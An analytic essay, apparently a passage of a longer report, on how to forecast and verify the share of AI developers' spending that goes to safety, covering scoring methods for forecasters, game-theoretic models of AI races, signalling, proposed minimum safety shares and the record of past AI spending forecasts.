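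To limit such bias, the organiser can name the judges and their sources of evidence in advance, and hide the panel's forecasts from them. The judges should estimate separately before they talk. But judges who see only public information are in effect a second panel with later news. A good score against their estimates shows that an expert can predict informed opinion, which may still be far from what the company spent.

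Proxies such as safety headcount and publications are easier to verify but may not follow spending. In the worked estimate for Anthropic, compute made up 79 percent of safety spending. If spending on compute doubled and headcount stayed the same, total safety spending would rise by 79 percent. Publications could fall because a company started keeping its findings secret, or rise because AI agents wrote more papers. Proxies work better as separate questions or calibration questions than as substitutes for the outcome.

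The most accurate option is an auditor with confidential access, who could apply the agreed definition to the company's records. The auditor could also score the forecasts without publishing the share, though detailed scores can reveal it. If two public forecasts were 4 and 8 percent and their squared errors were 9 and 1, the share must have been 7 percent. Announcing only that the second forecaster came closer would still reveal that the share was above 6 percent. Averaging the scores over several companies before publishing them would protect the individual figures.

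No public evidence compares these four methods on safety spending. An auditor is preferable if companies agree to one, and the next best option is a figure the company reports under a definition fixed in advance. A council is a reasonable fallback, as long as everyone understands that its estimate is not a verified outcome.

### Scoring without an outcome

Some methods score people only against one another's answers. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes one such method, peer prediction, in which the organiser rewards reports that help predict other people's reports. Each person's best response is then to be honest, provided everyone else is.

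The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The surprisingly popular method uses the same two questions to choose an answer, while the truth serum uses them to score people. Part of a person's score is:

ln(share of people who gave this answer / geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it)

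The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers. In the earlier question of whether a developer reached a 10 percent safety share, 70 percent said yes, but everybody predicted that 85 percent would. Those who said yes get ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19, for their answer, and those who said no get ln(0.30/0.15), or +0.69.

The method rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the developer reached 10 percent will expect more yes answers than someone who doesn't, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the panel predicts. Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members share the same prior beliefs and update them rationally, though the organiser doesn't have to know those beliefs. Such methods also assume that people who make the same observation end up with the same beliefs, which *Peer Truth Serum* (2017)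 argues is not reasonable in any known scenario.

That assumption would probably fail on a safety-spending panel. An employee and a newspaper reader might both answer yes, but the employee would know that the evidence was secret and predict fewer yes answers from others. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would reward honest opinions whether or not they were correct.

### Using other forecasters as the standard

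Reciprocal scoring is simpler. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* to split forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and score each person on how closely they predict the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and forecast well, each person's best strategy is to try to forecast the true outcome.

Forecasters can also win by agreeing without doing the research. Suppose three forecasters get a prize only if they give the same answer. They could all do careful research and arrive at a safety share of 4 percent, or they could all repeat Anthropic's published 6 percent. Either way, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the second outcome by assuming that at least one forecaster always makes a full effort, that the others know this, and that everybody who makes the effort expects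 the others to reach the same answer.

They tested the method on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers could be checked within weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win money for forecasts close to the outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a superforecaster panel. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so more negative numbers are better.

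| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, the two scored groups were equally accurate for practical purposes, and both beat the control group. The group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse across the percentiles. But the percentile comparison used the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, which isn't a proper score for percentiles because a forecaster would minimise it by giving their mean at all five levels.

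The experiment supports reciprocal scoring where good public data exist. It is weaker evidence for safety spending, where even superforecasters would have little to look up. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using reciprocal scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. A panel on safety spending could combine reciprocal scores with its calibration questions.

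Private knowledge is the greatest difficulty with reciprocal scoring. An expert who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. That works for an obscure article but not for a developer's secret compute plan. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of knowing the plan, the whole team would miss it 95 percent of the time, and an employee who knew it would do best to repeat the public figure. An organiser could use reciprocal scoring to encourage effort among outsiders, but should not use it to score insiders.

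## Why developers spend on safety and why they announce it

Past forecasting scores offer little guidance on predicting safety spending, so forecasters must reason partly from developers' incentives. According to a common argument, competing developers will spend less on safety than they would choose if they could all decide together. Its premises are that other people get much of the benefit of safety work, that the work slows a company relative to its rivals, and that outsiders can't check the spending.

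### Will developers spend too little?

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and would prevent $400 million of expected harm, only $60 million of which would fall on the developer. The project is worth doing, but the developer would lose $40 million by paying for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with three competing developers, where a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three. Each developer ignores the two-thirds of the loss that would fall on its rivals.

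The usual explanation for safety spending is that unsafe products lose customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this as a race between two teams that share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions moves faster but earns nothing if it is caught. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it gets 60 percent of the market instead of 50. Ignoring the cost of the precautions, skipping them raises the team's expected earnings only if the chance of being caught is below one in six.

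Customers and courts punish harms that are visible and limited, such as deleted files or a hacked network. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that people who expect AI to be safe, including President Trump, cite civil or criminal liability as a reason. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so one worth $2 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one. Even a very large catastrophe may not deter companies if it would hit all of them regardless of who caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players in a race with this kind of shared risk act as if the risk weren't there. Commercial pressure therefore gives more reason to expect spending on misuse safeguards than on preventing a loss of control over AI.

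How much safety work slows a company depends on how much of it the company does. Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Developers start with 50 percent of their compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. A developer that halved its capability research would take 22.1 months. By Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33 to about 27 percent if its two rivals did not slow down. But moving 5 percent of compute from capability research to safety would double the safety share, add about 0.6 months and lower the chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. The inputs are assumptions, but the results suggest that competition explains a company's refusal to slow down drastically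 much better than its refusal to double a small safety budget.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

The best-supported premise is that safety spending is hard to check. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about AI research stays inside the companies, which mostly disclose it voluntarily or not at all. A customer who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has no reason to pay the careful one more. Outside evaluators could help, but Mills reports that some people distrust them because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

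Employees can see more of what a developer does than customers can. They can turn down a job, resign or complain publicly, and Jan Leike criticized OpenAI publicly when he resigned. AI company employees also asked governments to "pace" frontier development in an open letter, to which Fist and colleagues responded. Pressure from employees should be strongest when safety researchers are scarce and could easily move to a rival. However, many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to want faster development. Insurers could demand inspections before they cover a developer, but they usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst AI disasters.

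Regulation addresses the argument more directly because it can bind every rival. In Gan's scenario, three racing developers face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Of the common rules that would delay them by at most 12 months, the best would cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute and lower that chance to 47 percent. Companies that would resist spending more on their own might therefore support a rule for everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a University of Chicago professor who models AI races, told UChicago Harris (2026) that calls for industry-wide rules needn't be purely public-minded, since such rules also reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

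The argument that developers underspend on safety without a common rule is fairly persuasive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that all invest less in safety than they would like and, as a result, end up in much the same relative positions. But the argument only compares spending with an ideal that nobody has measured. Either a 3 percent or a 20 percent safety share could be too low, so forecasters who accept the argument still need another source for their numbers.

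### A race between speed and safety

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early formal model of the problem from a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and it avoids disaster with probability *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

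Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back only if:

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower, so the chance of disaster is at least 80 percent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise that limit to 0.4.

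In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In a presentation of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), each firm finishes at a random time, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that finishes first. A catastrophe imposes a large loss on every firm, but if there is none, the winner takes a prize.

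A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let firm *i* put a share *xᵢ* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of finishing first is *xᵢ* divided by the sum of all the firms' speed shares, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is *xᵢ*. The prize is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs every firm *L*, so:

firm i's expected payoff = (chance that i finishes first) × (1 − xᵢ) − L × (overall chance of catastrophe)

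Each firm picks the share that maximises its own payoff. With *n* identical firms, they all settle on:

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1 + nL)

The table uses *L* = 1.

| Firms | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | −0.14 |

These safety shares are far higher than real ones, partly because this version has no penalty for waiting. The direction in which the shares change is more informative than their level. More rivals lower the safety share, and a bigger loss raises it (to 86 percent for three firms if *L* is 3). With five firms, each expects to lose from the race but still takes part. A firm that dropped out would still face a 27 percent risk of catastrophe from the other four, so its expected payoff would fall from −0.14 to −0.27.

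Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms and raises it when there are many.

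The simplified model also shows why a firm would want its rival to see its safety spending. Suppose one of two firms raises its safety share from 80 to 90 percent. If its rival believes this, the rival does best by raising its own share from 80 to about 85 percent, and the first firm's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If the rival doesn't believe it and stays at 80 percent, the first firm's expected payoff falls to 0.13. UChicago Harris describes a similar result in the full model, where a credible commitment to safety can slow rivals and leave everyone better off.

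Gan is less optimistic about such commitments. In Gan's model, if one of *N* equally fast developers slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer would be worth without it. That is 3 times for three developers and 15 times for five. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

Economists also disagree about the effect of additional rivals. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses a race in which crossing an unknown threshold threatens every player. In this model, most of the danger comes from the second competitor, and further competitors make the players less reckless. This gives forecasters reason to be cautious about predicting a lower safety share just because a new company has joined the race.

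These models leave out a lot. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have each firm make a single, permanent choice. Its own model lets two firms respond to each other, with a delay before either can see what the other has developed internally. Assuming a strict trade-off between speed and safety also leaves little room for training that makes an AI system both safer and more useful, which is a large part of what developers do.

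### What an announcement is worth

A company can say it takes safety seriously at almost no cost, whether or not it does. Economists call this cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that a careful company would find worthwhile and a careless one would not:

cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company

Delaying a model can be such a signal. Suppose a one-month delay costs any developer $200 million in sales, but gives a careful developer testing time that it wanted anyway and values at $100 million. If a reputation for safety is worth $150 million, only the careful developer will delay. A press release is free, so developers will issue one whether or not they are careful.

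Forecasters can allow for this difference by asking how likely each kind of company would be to make the announcement. Suppose a forecaster gives a developer a 30 percent chance of reaching a 10 percent safety share. The developer then makes a public pledge, which the forecaster would expect from 90 percent of developers that will reach that share and 80 percent of those that won't. The chance should rise only to about 33 percent. If the developer instead delays a model by six weeks, which the forecaster would expect from 40 percent of developers that will reach the share and 10 percent of those that won't, the chance should rise to 63 percent.

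Real delays are harder to interpret. Gan cites a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the company has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep pace. But a company may also blame safety when a model isn't ready or chips are short. Even when safety is the real reason, a delay is evidence of the company's priorities, not of how much it spends.

A pledge is more informative if someone can check it, because breaking it would then damage the company's reputation. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could provide such a check if they can see team lists and compute records. The 2026 shifts of compute and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence than a slogan because they took resources away from other work, but outsiders still can't tell how long the shifts will last.

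A company under pressure to show a high safety share can also relabel existing work. The developer in the earlier example, with 4 percent of its R&D compute in pure safety work and 10 percent in training that serves both safety and capability, could report a 10 percent safety share by counting 60 percent of the mixed training as safety. Reaching 10 percent by moving compute would take 6 percent of its R&D compute from other work, which at Anthropic's scale in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $350 million over six months. Relabelling needn't be dishonest, because much of the mixed training does make models safer. Still, if a company's safety share jumps while its safety staff, projects and total compute stay about the same, a forecaster should suspect a new definition.

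Investors can give a company the opposite incentive, to understate safety spending. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at multitrillion-dollar valuations and were under pressure to justify them with ever better models. The same mixed training sounds more profitable when described as product development than as safety work, so the developer might give investors the 4 percent figure and the public the 14 percent figure. It could also give investors no figure. According to Gan, Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in its prospectus and says it assesses compute as a total instead of by workload. Investors worried about lawsuits or a ban might prefer a higher safety figure, so developers won't necessarily understate it. Forecasters should at least note whom each figure was meant for before comparing figures.

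### What a minimum share would change

A legal minimum for safety spending would remove much of the competitive reason to underspend. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's 2026 pacing proposal would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. It would also limit which model a company may use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

The customer minimum matters because a developer can take compute for safety from either capability research or customers. If it must give at least 45 percent of its compute to customers and 15 percent to safety, at most 40 percent is left for capability research. With only the safety minimum, it could keep 50 percent in capability research and take the extra safety compute from customers.

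A developer required to put a minimum share of its compute into safety might race faster. In Gan's model, when all three developers must put 25 percent of their compute into safety, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The model exaggerates this response because its developers earn nothing from serving customers, but the risk is a good reason to pair the two minimums. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets neither minimum.

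Gan's paper on allocation is about whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. All its figures come from an assumed scenario, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and are not estimates of real risks. Taking compute from customers keeps research on schedule but gives customers less service now. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the danger at each stage and makes customers wait longer for better models.

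Developers can take compute for safety from capability research or from customers. The better source depends on whether customers can use the research chips once the takeoff period ends and research no longer needs them. If they can use them at once, delaying the end of the period loses a lot of service, so taking compute from research removes about a quarter less danger per unit of lost service than taking it from customers. If they can't use them, taking compute from research removes about a third more. The two sources do equally well if customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

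That threshold ranges from 36.5 to 240 percent, depending on how quickly extra service loses its value. Above 100 percent, the developer loses less by taking compute from research, however much customers can use. The same is true whenever research already takes more than 64 percent of compute, because each percentage point removed then causes little delay. Gan applies this rule to the share of at least 73 percent from Anthropic's accounts and concludes that the compute should come from capability research. That conclusion may not hold, because the 73 percent also covers free users and office use, and research alone could be below 64 percent.

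When developers spend compute on safety can matter as much as where that compute comes from. With research held at 50 percent of compute, a steady safety share of 14.8 percent, taken from compute that would otherwise serve customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss of service. This schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and falls to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. If early safety work is this valuable, a developer whose safety share falls isn't necessarily neglecting safety.

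A mandate would also affect what companies report. Developers below a 10 percent minimum would have a reason to relabel other work as safety work until they reached it, and those above might treat 10 percent as enough. Reported shares could then bunch just above the minimum even if actual safety work changed much less.

Fist and colleagues argue that AI policy should avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A law that required every company to double the share it spends on safety would disadvantage them, because a company at 12 percent would have to go to 24 while its rival went from 4 to 8. A common minimum of 10 percent would require no extra spending from the cautious company.

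A forecaster also has to judge whether any such law will pass. The AI Futures Project's more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the US and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, and Semafor said it read a bit like a fairy tale. A law setting a minimum share in one country would need much less cooperation, so it makes sense to estimate the two probabilities separately.

### What this means for forecasts

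A law or a serious incident can change spending suddenly, so a smooth trend may be the wrong kind of forecast. Suppose a developer will keep its safety share at 5 percent until such an event and at 12 percent afterwards. If the chance of the event is 20 percent a year, the expected share is 6.4 percent after one year and 9.1 percent after four. The median stays at 5 percent for three years and jumps to 12 percent in the fourth, because by then the event has probably happened. An organiser should ask forecasters for the chance of the event and for the share with and without it.

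Rival developers' safety spending may well rise and fall together. A law affects them all, a frightening accident at one company worries the others' staff and customers, and each company watches what the others do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a rival's choice in the previous round strongly predicted whether a player would choose the unsafe option, while the player's own previous choice predicted very little. Companies may not behave like players in a game, but the result fits the idea that both caution and recklessness spread between rivals.

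If developers' spending moves together, forecasts for the whole industry need wider ranges. Suppose forecasts for five equally large developers are each typically off by 3 percentage points. Their average is typically off by 1.3 points if the errors are independent, but by 2.5 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. However, a company can save money by relying on safety research that its rivals publish, which pushes the correlation down.

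A published forecast can also change the spending it predicts. If a respected panel forecasts an average safety share of 6 percent, a company at 3 percent may feel exposed, and one at 12 percent may decide it is spending too much. Suppose a developer would have spent 4 percent but moves 30 percent of the way towards the panel's forecast. A forecast of 10 percent raises its share to 5.8 percent. The panel's error is then 4.2 percentage points instead of 6, so its influence makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Campaigners on a panel have a motive to exploit this influence by forecasting high.

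Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. A forecast of 2 percent might alarm legislators into setting a 10 percent minimum, and the panel would then score badly for a forecast that would have been right if it had stayed private. Waiting until companies have set their budgets would reduce both effects, but a regulator would then get the forecast too late to use it. A better approach is to ask panelists what share they expect if the forecast stays private and what share they expect if it is published. The organiser should score only the answer for the option it chose, and make clear that a predicted average is not a recommended amount.

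## How averaged forecasts of AI spending compare with outcomes

No one appears to have checked an aggregate forecast of safety spending against an outcome. The one public forecasting question concerns 2029, and no developer has published what share of a full year's spending went to safety. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of other quantities, such as the cost of training a model, capital spending and company revenue. Most of those forecasts were too low, some by a factor of two or more. But nearly all were forecasts of totals, and a panel that underestimates total spending can still overestimate the share that goes to safety.

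### The largest training run

Among the quantities that a large panel has forecast, the cost of the largest AI experiment is the most similar to a secret budget. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. Participants forecast how much the largest experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They debated in teams and could revise their answers until 31 October. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that about 30 superforecasters and at most 21 experts answered the questions on AI inputs, and that only five or six of those experts specialised in AI.

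For 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The superforecasters' typical 90 percent range ran from $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million. By that estimate, spending had passed the superforecasters' median more than a year before the forecast date. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, cost about $170 million to train, almost five times the superforecasters' median and almost three times the experts'.

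Much of the error came from forecasters not knowing how much training already cost. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the AI Index later estimated the cost at almost $80 million. If that estimate is right, OpenAI had already spent more than twice the superforecasters' 2024 median before the tournament closed. The forecasters couldn't have known this, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023. Some teams wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, and many forecasters multiplied what they thought was the current cost by a modest factor.

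Going from $10 million to $35 million is a 3.5-fold increase. The same growth from $80 million would have given a forecast of $280 million, well above the estimate for Llama. So the people who started from $10 million may have expected more growth by 2024 than occurred, and still missed badly because their starting figure was too low. A panel forecasting safety spending would face the same difficulty at most developers.

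The longer-range forecasts had a different fault, in that they implied slow growth in spending between 2024 and 2050. The superforecasters' range implied only 6 to 11 percent a year, and the experts' range 6 to 20 percent. Epoch AI's default range, which extrapolated past trends, was 34 to 91 percent. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value and the others combine the panelists' 5th and 95th percentiles. Teams gave several reasons to expect slow growth: technology companies were cutting costs, a shortage of text would keep models small, and some of the recent spending might have been researchers showing off.

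The tournament's report classed forecasts below $110 million for 2030 as low. Its cut-off for 2024 was $40 million, just above the superforecasters' median for that year, so their 2030 median was probably around $100 million. The estimate for Llama already exceeds that. The experts started with much higher forecasts for 2030 than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which seems to have made them less accurate.

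Users of the public website Metaculus came closer on a similar question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which covers the cost of the most expensive run in each of several years. For one of those years, the crowd's median forecast was $127.7 million and the question resolved at $178 million. That outcome was well within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, which ran from about $60 million to $214 million. Metaculus lets users update their forecasts until a question closes, so they may have had information that was unavailable to XPT forecasters in 2022.

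### The tournament's wider record

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, those with known outcomes. The summary doesn't give a result for training costs, but it reports that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It found weak evidence that the median beat a "no-change" rule, which predicts that everything stays as it is, and no evidence that it beat a rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

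The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The share of a developer's spending that goes to safety could also change slowly. If managers set each year's safety budget by adjusting last year's, a forecast of no change will be hard to beat. But if a law or an accident can double the share within a year, that forecast will be accurate for a while and then badly wrong.

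Forecasters in the XPT greatly underestimated progress in AI but greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred, and domain experts 24.6 percent. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

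Forecasts of carbon capture may be a better guide to forecasts of safety spending than forecasts of AI benchmarks are. As with much safety work, whoever pays for carbon capture gets only a small part of the benefit, and experts on the problem may overestimate how much others will pay. The comparison is loose, because safety research also improves products and carbon capture doesn't. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every AI-related forecast will prove too low.

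### Capital spending

Wall Street analysts forecast what large technology companies will spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. The average of their forecasts, called the consensus, has been too low for three years running. Goldman Sachs wrote in December 2025 that the consensus had implied growth of about 20 percent at the start of both 2024 and 2025, and that actual growth exceeded 50 percent in both years. Spending was therefore at least 1.25 times the forecast each year (1.5/1.2). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, so a forecast too low by that ratio would have missed their spending by $80 billion or more.

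Goldman put the consensus forecast for 2026 at $527 billion. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend about 38 percent more. Actual spending may differ from these plans, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same companies, but neither is likely to explain a gap of almost $200 billion.

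These analysts had advantages that a safety-spending panel lacks. The companies publish their capital spending every quarter under accounting rules, and their managers tell investors roughly what to expect next. The analysts therefore knew the starting point almost exactly, and their errors came from misjudging growth. Capital spending also rises directly with demand for AI, while a safety budget may not.

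### Private investment and data centres

LEAP has asked experts to forecast two related totals for 2030, so neither forecast can be scored yet. The median expert expected global private investment in AI to double from the $130 billion reported for 2024 to $260 billion, or grow about 12 percent a year. Revenue and capital spending have grown several times as fast, which suggests that the forecast is too low.

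The investment series has large gaps, however. Our World in Data, which publishes it, warns that it covers only certain deals in private companies and may leave out companies' internal R&D, data centres and the cost of researchers, a warning Murphy and colleagues repeat. Anthropic's $81 billion share sale in November 2026 equalled 62 percent of the series' total for 2024, but it probably wouldn't count because it was a public offering. Most safety spending probably wouldn't count either, because developers pay for it out of their internal R&D budgets. Even a perfect forecast of this series would therefore be weak evidence that a panel can forecast safety budgets.

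The other question was about the capacity of hyperscale data centres, those that can draw at least 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency estimates that they had 36 gigawatts worldwide in 2024. In LEAP's fourth wave, the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86 and the median member of the public 83. These forecasts imply growth of 15 to 17 percent a year.

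The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the experts' median fits the agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The midpoint of that range is 85, close to all three medians. If many panelists started from the projection, their agreement is not independent support for it. Capacity could also grow more slowly than capital spending without either forecast being wrong, because a data centre can take years to open and much of the money goes on chips. These forecasts can be checked in 2030, but they are not yet evidence about accuracy.

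### Company revenue

AI companies' revenue was the biggest surprise in a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and posts on X. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion by the end of the year. The outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI.

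Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If a group that took AI this seriously was too cautious about revenue, a more typical panel might have been even further off.

Epoch AI considers whether respondents mistakenly forecast total revenue for the year instead of annualized revenue, which would be higher at a growing company. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly used annualized revenue, two clearly used the full-year total, and the rest were vague. Misreading therefore probably wasn't the main cause.

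An outdated starting point was a bigger problem. The survey form gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The miss splits neatly into two parts:

outcome / forecast = (true start / stated start) × (actual growth / expected growth)

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40) = 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.90

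Almost half of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the outdated figure on the form. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have forecast $21.8 billion. This assumes they all started from the figure on the form, though some may have known that it was out of date. Epoch AI puts the corrected forecast at up to $19.2 billion, based on the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents mentioned. By either estimate, an organiser could have removed a large part of the error by looking up a newer figure.

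Revenue forecasts for 2026 were too low again. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year, and that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters who learn from a run of low forecasts can also overcorrect. Todd, who sits on LEAP's panel, had forecast $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may prove too high.

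Todd attributes his early errors to a change in the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable, but it meant his forecast would be wrong whichever trend continued. A panel would face the same choice over the extra compute that OpenAI moved to safety work in 2026.

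### Comparing the misses

Dividing each outcome by the forecast puts the misses on one scale. A result above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Quantity | Median or average forecast | Outcome | Outcome / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by 2024, superforecasters | $35 million | About $170 million | 4.9 |
| Largest training run by 2024, XPT experts | $60 million | About $170 million | 2.8 |
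| Most expensive training run in one year, Metaculus | $127.7 million | $178 million | 1.4 |
| Capital spending, 2024 and 2025 | Growth of about 20% | Growth of over 50% | At least 1.25 |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $527 billion | $725 billion planned | 1.4 |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Revenue of two AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | At least 1.1, if revenue doesn't fall |
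| Carbon captured from air, 2024, superforecasters | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.03 |

The forecasts had different horizons, so the forecasters with the largest ratio weren't necessarily the worst. The XPT closed 26 months before the end of 2024. The superforecasters' error, spread evenly over that time, was a factor of about 2.1 a year, close to the factor of 1.9 for the one-year revenue forecast.

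Forecast errors seem to be smaller where companies disclose more. Companies report capital spending in their published accounts, and those forecasts were off by a quarter to two-fifths. Outsiders know private companies' revenue from announcements and leaks, and the 2025 forecast was off by almost half. Training costs were secret, and the XPT forecasts were off by a factor of three to five. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the forecasters also differed. But knowing the current value very likely helps, and safety spending is among the least disclosed figures.

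All the AI totals come from the same boom, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than seven. A forecaster who underestimated demand for AI in 2024 would have been too low on chips, data centres and revenue. If demand fell in 2027, the same forecaster could overestimate all three. Multiplying the next forecast by 1.5 because past ones were too low would therefore be a bet that the boom will continue, rather than a correction for a known bias.

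### Why a low total doesn't mean a low share

Safety spending can rise in dollars while falling as a share of total spending. Suppose a panel expects a developer to spend $10 billion, with 5 percent ($500 million) going to safety. The developer actually spends $30 billion, with 3 percent ($900 million) going to safety. The panel's dollar forecast was 44 percent below the outcome, but its forecast of the share was two-thirds above it. A funder looking at dollars and a regulator looking at shares would therefore disagree about whether the panel was too pessimistic about safety.

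The general relationship is:

(actual share / forecast share) = (actual safety dollars / forecast safety dollars) / (actual total / forecast total)

In the example, this is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. The record of past forecasts provides evidence only about the last term. The change in the share depends on how much of an unexpected rise in spending goes to safety.

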